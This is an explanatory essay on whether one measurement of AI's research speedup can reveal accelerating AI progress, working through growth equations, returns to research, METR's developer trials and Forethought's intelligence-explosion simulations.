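# Can one measurement of AI's research speedup show that AI progress is accelerating?

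## The size of a speedup, its change over time and the feedback behind it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own systems in the research that produces the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and sometimes suggest which experiments to try. Company staff and outside evaluators have begun to publish estimates of how much this speeds up the research, usually as a multiple. A 2× speedup means that five months of research with AI yield as much progress as ten months without it.

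A measurement of AI's research speedup compares how fast a lab works with AI to how fast the same lab would work without it on the same date. The ratio of the two speeds is the speedup multiplier, m. Without an earlier or later measurement for comparison, the figure is a snapshot. But people usually want to know whether AI progress is getting faster and whether AI is the cause, and researchers disagree about whether a snapshot can answer that.

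### Three labs with the same reading

Suppose somebody knows three labs' multipliers for three consecutive years. An outside evaluator visits each lab once, in the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 (the visit) | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lab B | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Lab C | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The evaluator measures a multiplier of 2 at all three labs. Lab A's multiplier stays at 2 from year to year. Lab B's grows by about 40 per cent a year. Lab C's falls by half over the period, which could happen if staff have used AI to finish the work it does well and are left with work it does badly, or if the faster researchers now have to wait for the same chips. Every lab had a multiplier of 1 before it had AI, so all three multipliers rose at some point. The evaluator's visit doesn't show when they rose or whether they are still rising.

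Forecasters use the multiplier in much this sense. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to their AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define it as the number of weeks a lab would need without recent AI to match one week of work with it. The lab can't add much computing power in either case, so the multiplier covers better algorithms but not bigger training runs. They forecast a multiplier of 5 for an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, 25 for one that can do the job of the best researcher, and 250 for one that far surpasses any human researcher. The forecast is dramatic because the multiplier rises from 5 to 250. A single measurement of 5 couldn't show such a rise, because it would also fit a lab whose multiplier stays at 5.

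### Two situations or two dates

In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an estimate that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. This figure of 2 is a pace ratio, which compares the current pace of progress with the pace in an earlier period, not with the pace of an imagined lab without AI.

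A multiplier of 2 is easy to confuse with a pace ratio of 2, but a lab can have either one without the other. Suppose a lab doubled the efficiency of its software last year without using AI. That used up the easy findings, so the same staff working without AI would move at half that speed this year. With AI, they match last year's speed. The multiplier is 2 because they move twice as fast as they would without AI, but the pace ratio is 1 because they move no faster than last year. A lab that bans AI tools but hires enough people and buys enough chips to move twice as fast as last year has a multiplier of 1 and a pace ratio of 2.

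A simple identity connects the two figures:

pace ratio = (m now ÷ m then) × (pace without AI now ÷ pace without AI then)

A snapshot gives one of the four quantities on the right, and even a full series of multipliers gives only two. Lab B's multiplier doubled from 1.4 to 2.8 between the first year and the third. If its pace without AI halved over the same period, the lab would end up moving as fast as it did at the start. Lab C could speed up despite its falling multiplier if it bought chips quickly enough.

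### Faster researchers and faster progress

Many of the published figures describe researchers, who are one input to progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives two such figures, neither of which is a speedup multiplier. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI model, though the company expects the true uplift to have been somewhat lower. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

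The poll comes closest to measuring researcher uplift, or u, which the rest of the argument relies on. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now achieve with it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calls this serial uplift and distinguishes it from parallel uplift, which is how many times more researchers the lab would need. Quadrupling the staff helps much less than having the present staff work four times as fast, because extra people have to coordinate and cannot build on results that their colleagues have not produced yet.

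Estimates of AI's effect also depend heavily on whether people are asked about the speed or the value of their work. METR asked 349 technical workers about both between February and April 2026. The median answer was 3× for speed and between 1.4× and 2× for value, depending on how METR worded the value question. These are self-reports, and participants in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

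An example from METR (2026) shows how a speedup can differ from the gain in value even when everybody answers accurately. Before AI, an engineer with an eight-hour day writes four documents and four pieces of code, at an hour each. AI halves the time for code, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pieces of code. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours, a speedup of 1.5. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two, because the engineer writes some of the extra code only now that it takes less time. The difference between the two speedups grows as the tool improves. If AI makes code five times faster to write, in a variant where each piece used to take five hours, the speedups are 1.67 and 3.

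Even a perfect measure of uplift would show only how much more productive researchers had become. AI research also needs computing power to run the experiments that show which ideas work, and making researchers faster does not give them more chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold uplift would make algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast. Overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, because he attributes roughly a third of it to larger training runs, which the uplift does not affect. The constants in this calculation are Greenblatt's guesses, but as long as experiments need scarce chips, the speedup in AI progress will be smaller than the uplift.

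### Acceleration and self-acceleration

Acceleration is a rise in the pace of progress over time, whatever the cause. It can come from more staff or more chips. Self-acceleration is the narrower case in which the pace rises because better AI speeds up the research that improves AI further.

People can agree on the size of an acceleration and still disagree about its cause. METR attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share falls below half once that extra computing power is counted.

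An acceleration that AI causes can also happen only once. If a lab adopts a coding tool this year and the tool never improves, the multiplier might rise from 1 to 2 and then stay there, as it does at Lab A. Self-acceleration needs a feedback loop in which faster research produces a better tool, which then speeds up research further. Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for the far end of this process, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and states that AI has not reached that point. The loop can start well before then, while people still choose the problems and judge the results.

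Whether the feedback loop speeds up depends on how quickly new findings get harder to make. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and three months, the third takes four and a half months, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, it arrives after a month and a half, the next comes sooner still, and progress accelerates.

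In either version, an evaluator who arrived at the end of the second month would find two AI researchers writing a total of two papers a month, twice the original output, even though one version is about to slow down and the other to speed up.

Real research is harder to interpret than the toy example, and specialists have not settled which version it resembles. At a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts disagreed about how quickly AI research would be automated and how consequential that would be, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

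### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way to write this contest down, the semi-endogenous growth model. Forethought points to its main success: it can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. More people were looking, and new ideas were getting harder to find. For AI software the model takes this form:

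g = a(uL)^λ S^(−β)

- S is the software level: how much capability a developer's algorithms and training methods get from a fixed amount of computing power.
- g is the growth rate of S, and so the pace of software progress. Acceleration means that g rises.
- L is the human research staff and u is researcher uplift. Their product uL is research effort, so a hundred researchers with an uplift of 2 count as two hundred.
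- λ (lambda) is the gain from adding effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, it raises the pace by about 41 per cent.
- β (beta) is the rate at which findings get harder. At β = 1, each doubling of the software level halves the growth that the same effort brings.
- a stands for everything else, including the computing power available for experiments, which the equation holds fixed.

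The assumption that computing power stays fixed is a large one. Kwa puts its growth at threefold a year, and a lab with three times the chips would speed up even without help from AI. Holding computing power fixed isolates the loop between software and research, but it leaves out the chips that real labs constantly add. The equation also counts one researcher working at double speed as two researchers, which blurs Kwa's distinction between serial and parallel uplift.

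Removing the AI on a given date sets u to 1 and leaves a, L and S unchanged. Dividing the pace with AI by the pace without it therefore gives the speedup multiplier, m = u^λ. Greenblatt's conversion for algorithmic research has this form, with λ = 0.55. An uplift of 4 gives a multiplier of a little over 2.1, and a multiplier of 2 requires an uplift of about 3.5. The exponent β does not appear in m, so two labs can report the same multiplier even if findings get harder several times faster at one than at the other.

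The equation also fits the lab whose g did not change. With β = 1, the doubling of its software level halved S^(−β), and AI offset this by raising u^λ from 1 to 2.

Much of the argument about self-acceleration depends on the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, known as the returns to research. It is the number of times the software level doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If effort grows at a steady rate n, the extra effort raises the pace of software progress, g, at the rate λn, while the growing difficulty of new findings lowers it at the rate βg. The pace holds steady when the two rates are equal, which gives g/n = λ/β. Total effort to date then also grows at the rate n, so each doubling of it brings r doublings of software. In Forethought's toy model, r is about 0.63 in the version where progress fizzles and about 1.7 in the version where it runs away. Estimates for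 real AI research fall on both sides of 1.

The equation takes researcher uplift, u, as given, but better software raises u, and this creates the feedback. The uplift elasticity, ε (epsilon), measures the feedback's strength as the percentage rise in u that follows a one per cent rise in the software level. The toy model sets ε at 1, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In a lab where people still do part of the work, ε could be lower, or higher for a while if each new model takes over a task that had held everybody up. With staff and computing fixed, the feedback makes progress accelerate when better software raises u^λ faster than it shrinks S^(−β).

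### Proposals to slow or pause

The question has some urgency for policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may help to build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Such a wait lengthens every cycle of the feedback loop, whether or not anyone has shown that the cycles are getting shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the proposal a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, also without requiring a measurement first, while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

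Forethought suggests that companies commit in advance not to exceed a certain pace of software progress, for example five times the recent pace, without specific precautions in place. This threshold is a pace ratio, so a company can check it only if it has a record of its earlier pace. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for progress that AI accelerates. The company wants the world to have the option of a coordinated slowdown or a temporary pause, and it acknowledges that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If the trigger were a measured speedup multiplier of 2, the evaluator's visit in the second year would set it off at Labs A, B and C, even though AI's contribution would still be growing only at Lab B.

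## The view that one measurement cannot show acceleration

On the strictest view, even an evaluator who measured a lab's speedup multiplier with no survey bias or noise in the data couldn't say whether progress will accelerate, because the same multiplier is consistent with very different futures. The growth equation can be solved exactly for some of these futures.

### One jump, three futures

A lab works without AI until a coding system raises researcher uplift from 1 to 4 in a single week. With λ = 0.5, four times the research effort doubles the pace (4^0.5 = 2), so an evaluator who visits that week measures a speedup multiplier of 2. The pace after that depends on how quickly findings get harder (β), how quickly the staff grows (n) and whether better software raises uplift further (ε), none of which affects the measurement.

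In the simplest future, the pace of progress doubles once and stays doubled. If findings never get harder, β is 0 and the software level drops out of the growth equation, which leaves g = a(uL)^λ. With a constant staff, nothing on the right-hand side changes after the jump, so the multiplier would not be a sign of continuing acceleration.

Now let findings get harder, with β = 0.5, and let the staff grow at n = 0.4 a year, which compounds to about 49 per cent. Before the jump the pace was steady at g* = λn/β = 0.4, with hiring pushing it up at λn = 0.2 a year and harder findings pulling it down at the same rate, βg. The jump raises the pace to 0.8. That doubles the downward pull to 0.4, but hiring still pushes at only 0.2, so the pace begins to fall:

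dg/dt = g(λn − βg)

Starting from 2g*, the solution is

g = g*/(1 − ½e^(−λnt))

The pace is 1.69 times g* after one year, 1.23 times after five and 1.07 times after ten, so the boost fades and the lab returns to its old pace. Over all later years, the extra growth adds up to (ln 2)/β, which leaves the software level 2^(1/β) = 4 times higher than it would have been without the jump. A fourfold gain takes about three and a half years at the old pace, so the lab ends up that far ahead of its old schedule.

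Uplift stays at 4 in both of these futures. Suppose instead that it rises in proportion to the software level (ε = 1), with β and n as in the fading boost. Every improvement in software then raises u^λ by the same factor as it shrinks S^(−β), so difficulty no longer slows the lab down and hiring raises the pace at a rate of 0.2 a year. The pace reaches 2.44 times g* after one year and 5.44 times after five. This result is sensitive to ε. At ε = 0.5 the pace would stay at twice its old level, and at any value above 1 it would climb even without hiring.

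The table gives the pace as a multiple of the pace before the jump.

| | Lasting doubling | Fading boost | Growing uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast findings get harder (β) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Staff growth per year (n) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Uplift elasticity (ε) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multiplier just after the jump | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pace just after the jump | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pace after one year | 2 | 1.69 | 2.44 |
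| Pace after five years | 2 | 1.23 | 5.44 |
| Multiplier after one year | 2 | 2 | 3.11 |

Measuring the multiplier again after a year would identify the lab with growing uplift, but the other two labs would both still show a multiplier of 2. At the lab with the fading boost, taking the AI away would halve the pace on any date, even twenty years later, when the lab moves no faster than it did before it had AI. To distinguish the fading boost from the lasting doubling, the evaluator has to measure the pace itself.

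The dates matter too. One measurement of the pace before the jump and another just after it give a pace ratio of 2 in all three futures. Waiting three months helps very little, because the paces are then 2, 1.91 and 2.10 times the old one, and no real measurement is precise enough to tell these apart. (For the same reason, the multiplier is a decent guide to the next few months whichever future is the true one. It fails as a guide to the next few years.)

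### Two theories of economic growth

Economists have long argued about the lasting doubling and the fading boost in whole economies rather than AI labs. The lasting doubling comes from Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), where the number of new designs is proportional both to the number of skilled people working in research and to the number of existing designs. An engineer today may have no more schooling than one a hundred years ago, but invents more because there are another century's designs to build on. The growth rate is new designs divided by existing ones, so it depends only on research effort, and permanently putting more people into research permanently raises growth. This is the growth equation with β = 0 and λ = 1, though Romer says that setting λ to 1 is not important for how the model behaves over time.

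Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He considered whether research opportunities are running out to be an empirical question that this kind of theory could not resolve. He chose his equation partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities were running out.

Five years later, Jones (1995) looked for that evidence in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. If growth were proportional to research effort, it should have risen about fivefold, but it hardly changed. Jones also fitted a straight trend line to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The line overestimated income per person in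 1987 by only about 5 per cent.

Jones changed Romer's model so that existing knowledge helps researchers less (a β above 0 in the growth equation). Long-run growth then depends on how fast the research workforce grows, not on its size. A one-off increase in research raises the growth rate temporarily and leaves the economy permanently richer, but growth then returns to its earlier rate. Jones calls this fading boost "level effects but not growth effects". He found a similar pattern in investment, where a permanent increase raised growth for at most eight to ten years.

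Defenders of constant returns replied that an economy keeps adding new products. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product gets no more research than before. National totals would then not show whether findings get harder to make within any one field, so testing this reply required data on single products.

### Eighteen times the research at the same pace

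Computer chips are the best-known test of constant returns to research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) finds that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s. In Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper on the same data, density grows by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling every two years, while research effort rises 18-fold. They measured effort as the research spending of some 40 chip companies and equipment makers, divided by the wages of skilled workers. The multiple depends on whose spending they count. It is 8 in their most cautious version and almost 350 with Intel's spending alone, but every version is inconsistent with constant returns.

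A single measurement of the chip industry in 2014 could have shown a large speedup from its additional researchers. With only as many researchers as in 1971, chips would have improved 18 times slower in 2014 if the pace of improvement is proportional to research effort, as Bloom and colleagues assume in their main estimates. With λ = 0.5, they would have improved about four times slower. Either figure would be a correct measure of the additional researchers' contribution in 2014, yet chips were improving no faster than they had four decades earlier.

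Beyond chips, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort across the American economy rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s without any increase in productivity growth. They also found falling research productivity in crop yields, medicine and most of the listed companies they examined. But cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it became less so, which suggests that findings in a young field can get easier to make for a while. AI research might be in such a phase, and one measurement couldn't show that either.

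Their estimates also show that the same speedup can have very different effects in different fields. The 2017 paper puts β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole American economy. In a fading boost, a one-off doubling of the pace eventually multiplies the level by 2^(1/β), which is 32 for chips and about 1.2 for the economy.

### A slowdown that told little about the next year

A single measurement can also understate how important AI is about to become. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used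 the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. This 40-point overestimate makes METR wary of surveys. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

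Programmers in the trial took 19 per cent longer with AI, which means they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. The trial carefully measured a particular group in early 2025, and the slowdown survived most of the checks that Becker and colleagues ran. But it gave no information about whether AI would still slow skilled programmers down the following year. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results did not imply that future models would fail to speed up developers, even in exactly the same setting.

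METR then tried to get a later measurement from the same kind of trial. It began a second round in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that they did not consider the result reliable.

The raw estimates in METR (2026) point towards a speedup. Returning developers' tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new developers' tasks took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

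The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent told METR that they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

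METR still thinks developers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, largely because of what participants said in conversation. It calls the trial data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

Measuring again may not settle the question. The two trials used different AI tools, but they also differed in pay, participants and the tasks people were willing to submit, so the change from 19 per cent more time with AI to 18 per cent less does not cleanly measure a trend. The bias also grows with the effect being measured, because the more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people who will work without it.

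One way around this is to let everybody use AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because everyone had AI, this figure measures the gain from one model to the other and is not a speedup multiplier in the usual sense.

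### Doubts about the number itself

Nate Rush, who led the 2025 trial with Joel Becker, has objected to relying on one metric even for the size of the effect. In a July 2026 post, Kwa argued from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that researcher uplift there was probably above 2. In comments on a draft, recorded in a note to the post, Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single metric. Rush wrote that in the early days of recursive self-improvement, "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". If AI uses 1.5 times as much code to do the same job, and roughly half of the code has very little value, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.5 and Kwa's argument no longer works.

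Rush doubts that a count of merged code correctly measures today's uplift. The objection about futures is separate, because the lasting doubling, the fading boost and the growing uplift could each follow even if today's multiplier is exactly right. An evaluator has to deal with both problems. More metrics on the same date would help with Rush's by showing whether surveys, code counts and experiments agree, but they wouldn't show whether the multiplier is rising, falling or holding steady.

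Both problems came up when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and cited a survey of its staff. METR judged that the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for evidence that could be a leading indicator. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

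### A level with a theory behind it

The argument from different futures has a limit, because a single measurement can predict a trend when combined with knowledge of the process. A doctor who measures the amount of a drug in a patient's blood once, and who knows the drug's half-life, can estimate how much will be left tomorrow. Similarly, the imaginary lab's three futures diverge because β, n and ε differ. Anybody who knew these values and λ could calculate each future from the multiplier of 2, which is how the table was produced.

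Economists make forecasts like this. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) argues that American growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because of rising education, a better allocation of talent and resources, and a growing share of effort devoted to research. He infers that growth could slow markedly in future. His inference comes from a model, which implies that these sources of growth raise the level of income but cannot keep the growth rate up indefinitely, so it doesn't require a slowdown to have already appeared in the data.

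Such a forecast relies on a theory with a mixed record. Semi-endogenous models explain why chips kept improving at the same pace even as research effort grew eighteenfold. But critics point out that the same models have repeatedly predicted a fall in productivity growth that did not happen. A forecast for AI research would also have to assume that relationships estimated from decades of human research still hold when software does a growing share of the work.

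The model's parameters also have to be estimated from data. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, compared rival models and concluded that without empirical estimates of their parameters it is impossible to say which best describes long-run growth. A doctor can rely on a drug's half-life because pharmacologists have followed the drug through many patients, taking blood from each more than once. Predicting a lab's future from one multiplier likewise requires a history of research effort and software progress from which to estimate how fast new findings become harder to make. That history needn't consist of earlier multipliers or come from the same lab.

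## The view that one measurement is enough if returns to research are known

With values for the growth equation's parameters, an evaluator can calculate from today's pace of progress whether that pace is rising, and how quickly, without measuring it again next year. Some of the best-known forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI keeps improving the research that improves AI, rest on a calculation of this kind. The calculation is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in getting the right numbers to put into it.

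### How the pace itself changes

In the growth equation, g = a(uL)^λ S^(−β), the staff (L) grows at the rate n and the software level (S) at the rate g. Researcher uplift (u) follows the software with elasticity ε, so uplift grows at the rate εg and research effort, uL, at εg + n. The exponent λ scales that growth, harder findings subtract βg, and the proportional change in the pace is

(dg/dt)/g = (ελ − β)g + λn

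The term ελg is the feedback from better software, which raises uplift and so raises the pace. The term βg is the drag from findings getting harder to make as the software improves. Both are larger at a fast-moving lab, which gets better tools sooner but also uses up its easy findings sooner. The term λn is the contribution from hiring, which doesn't depend on how fast the software is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same balance in a more general form, in which research effort includes chips as well as people.

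With a constant staff, the hiring term disappears and the pace rises only if ελ is greater than β. Dividing by β turns this into a condition on the returns to research, r = λ/β:

εr > 1

A lab can meet the condition with high returns or a strong link from software to uplift. If r is 2, an ε just over 0.5 is enough, but if r is 0.5, ε has to be above 2, which means each one per cent gain in software has to raise uplift by more than two per cent.

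The speedup multiplier does not appear in this condition. It matters only because it raises g, which sets how fast the feedback and the drag act. Suppose two labs would move equally fast without AI, but one has a multiplier of 2 and the other has a multiplier of 4. With the same ε and r, and no hiring, the pace at the second lab changes twice as fast, whether it is rising or falling. If εr is below 1, the lab with the higher multiplier slows down sooner. The evaluator also needs the pace to use the formula, because doubling a slow pace and doubling a fast pace give different values of g.

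Hiring can raise the pace even where εr is below 1, because λn is positive at any growing lab. The pace stops rising when it reaches λn/(β − ελ). Buying chips, which raises a in the growth equation, can also cause acceleration without self-acceleration.

In this example, a lab has λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, so r is 1.25. Its software pace is g = 1 a year, which multiplies the software level by about 2.7 each year. The table shows how fast the pace is changing today and what it will be after five years, for three values of ε.

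| | Constant staff: change in pace today | Constant staff: pace after five years | Staff growing at n = 0.4: change in pace today | Staff growing at n = 0.4: pace after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | +10% a year | 2.0 | +30% a year | 19 |
| ε = 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | +20% a year | 2.7 |
| ε = 0.5 | −15% a year | 0.57 | +5% a year | 1.19 |

With a constant staff, the break-even is ε = 0.8. Once the lab is hiring, the pace rises in every row, including the one where the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. An evaluator who visited the ε = 0.5 lab twice, a year apart, would find a real acceleration of about 5 per cent, though the pace there can never rise above 1.33. So even a second measurement doesn't reveal self-acceleration until somebody subtracts the contribution of hiring. (The 19 in the top row is a warning about the equation. Feedback and hiring together would send the pace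 to infinity after about five and a half years, so something the equation leaves out has to intervene.)

The answer is also sensitive to small errors in β. At ε = 1 with a constant staff, the pace rises by 20 per cent a year if β is 0.3, by 10 per cent if β is 0.4, and not at all if β is 0.5.

### When AI does all the research

The elasticity ε is easiest to determine when AI does all the research, which is the case most of the theory covers. Software that is twice as good then supplies twice the research effort, as in the toy model of AI researchers writing papers, so ε is 1 and the condition εr > 1 becomes the more familiar r > 1.

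Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyse this case in the Forethought paper that contains the toy model. They use the name ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) for an AI that can replace every remote research worker at a leading company. They call it a software intelligence explosion if progress then keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, and a fizzle if progress slows down.

Some software improvements let a lab run more copies of an AI, and others make each copy more capable. Eth and Davidson count a capability gain as one doubling of software if it adds as much cognitive output as running twice as many copies would. This definition makes ε equal to 1, and all the uncertainty about how much a smarter AI helps research becomes uncertainty about r. Eth and Davidson concede that the unit is less clear before full automation, when people still do some of the work.

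They calculate from r how long each doubling takes. Suppose two labs each double their software in the first month after full automation. If r is 0.7 at one lab, its next doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last, from a workforce twice the size, so it takes 35 per cent longer. Its next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3 at the other lab, its next doubling needs only 1.26 times as much research and takes 63 per cent as long, and its next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Measuring the speedup in the first month would not distinguish the two labs, but knowing r would. The calculation sets λ at 1. With a lower λ both labs would change pace more gradually, but progress would still speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

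Progress that eventually fizzles can still be fast at first. With r at 0.9 and a first doubling in three days, Eth and Davidson get 30 doublings in the first year. That equals about five years of overall AI progress at the recent rate, which includes gains from both extra hardware and software. They get about a year and a half's worth in the second year and about one year's worth in the third. For someone preparing for the next twelve months, the size of the initial speedup may matter more than whether r is above 1.

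Conversely, an explosion can be slow. With staff and chips fixed, the pace of progress is proportional to the software level raised to the power ελ − β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) puts this exponent at 0.39 on current estimates, so software has to double about 8.5 times before progress is ten times as fast as today. In the worked example above, which also meets the condition r > 1, the exponent is only 0.1 at ε = 1, so a tenfold pace would take 33 doublings.

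An r of exactly 1 would give steady exponential growth, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. Eth and Davidson think people might bring it about by putting up barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow. Lockdowns kept COVID's reproduction number near 1 in many countries for a similar reason. If that happened with AI, a value of r from before people reacted would poorly predict the pace of progress afterwards.

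### When people still do part of the work

No lab has fully automated its research, so the ε that matters for a measurement in 2026 is the one for a mixture of people and AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives that, as software improves, this ε settles at the smaller of two rates. The first is the rate at which the lab's effective computing power grows. The second is the rate at which the remaining human-only tasks stop limiting the rest of the research as AI takes them over. If AI never learned to choose good experiments, the second rate would limit ε, however cheap AI became to run.

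In the meantime, ε can change a lot. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a while and then fails. Suppose a lab relies on two algorithms, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Early on, each improvement noticeably reduces the total compute the lab needs. Once that algorithm uses almost no compute, the other accounts for nearly all of the total, and further improvements to the first hardly matter. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

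A shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the feedback in a similar way. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu show that if labour is a poor enough substitute for chips, research effort has an upper bound however much AI labour a lab adds. A snapshot combined with today's ε therefore gives a forecast only while ε stays roughly constant.

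### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts the calculation on the day a company fully automates its research. On that day, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system is as capable as that person but thinks 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed from then on.

The core of this view is the growth equation, refined so that research effort combines labour, raised to the power α, with computing power for experiments, raised to the power 1 − α. Extra labour on the same chips therefore adds less to research effort, and the product λα, which Forethought calls p, replaces λ. Returns to research become r = p/β, and each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.

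Forethought treats the size of the initial speedup and the returns to research as separate unknowns and draws them independently, many thousands of times if need be, from wide ranges:

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain from doubling parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
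| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimate of the speedup comes mostly from surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, which gave answers between 10 and 28. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains. Forethought also assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so a speedup of 8 shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. After that, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero when the software reaches its limits.

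Doubling the initial speedup makes everything in the simulation happen twice as fast and doubles the top speed, but it doesn't affect whether the pace rises or falls after the jump. That depends on r. Forethought puts the chance that the pace rises, at least at first, at about 60 per cent. With the median values, the pace rises until training has become roughly a few thousand times more efficient, then falls because r has dropped below 1. Anyone still relying on a correct measurement of r from the first day would then wrongly expect the pace to keep rising.

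In about 60 per cent of runs, more than three years' worth of recent AI progress fits into one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten years' worth. The first figure happens to match the chance of a rising pace, but the two events are different. A lab with an initial speedup of 32 can make three years' worth of progress in one year while its pace is falling, whereas a lab with a speedup of 2 and an r barely above 1 has a rising pace but makes far less than three years' worth. Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers and advises against reading more than one significant figure into them.

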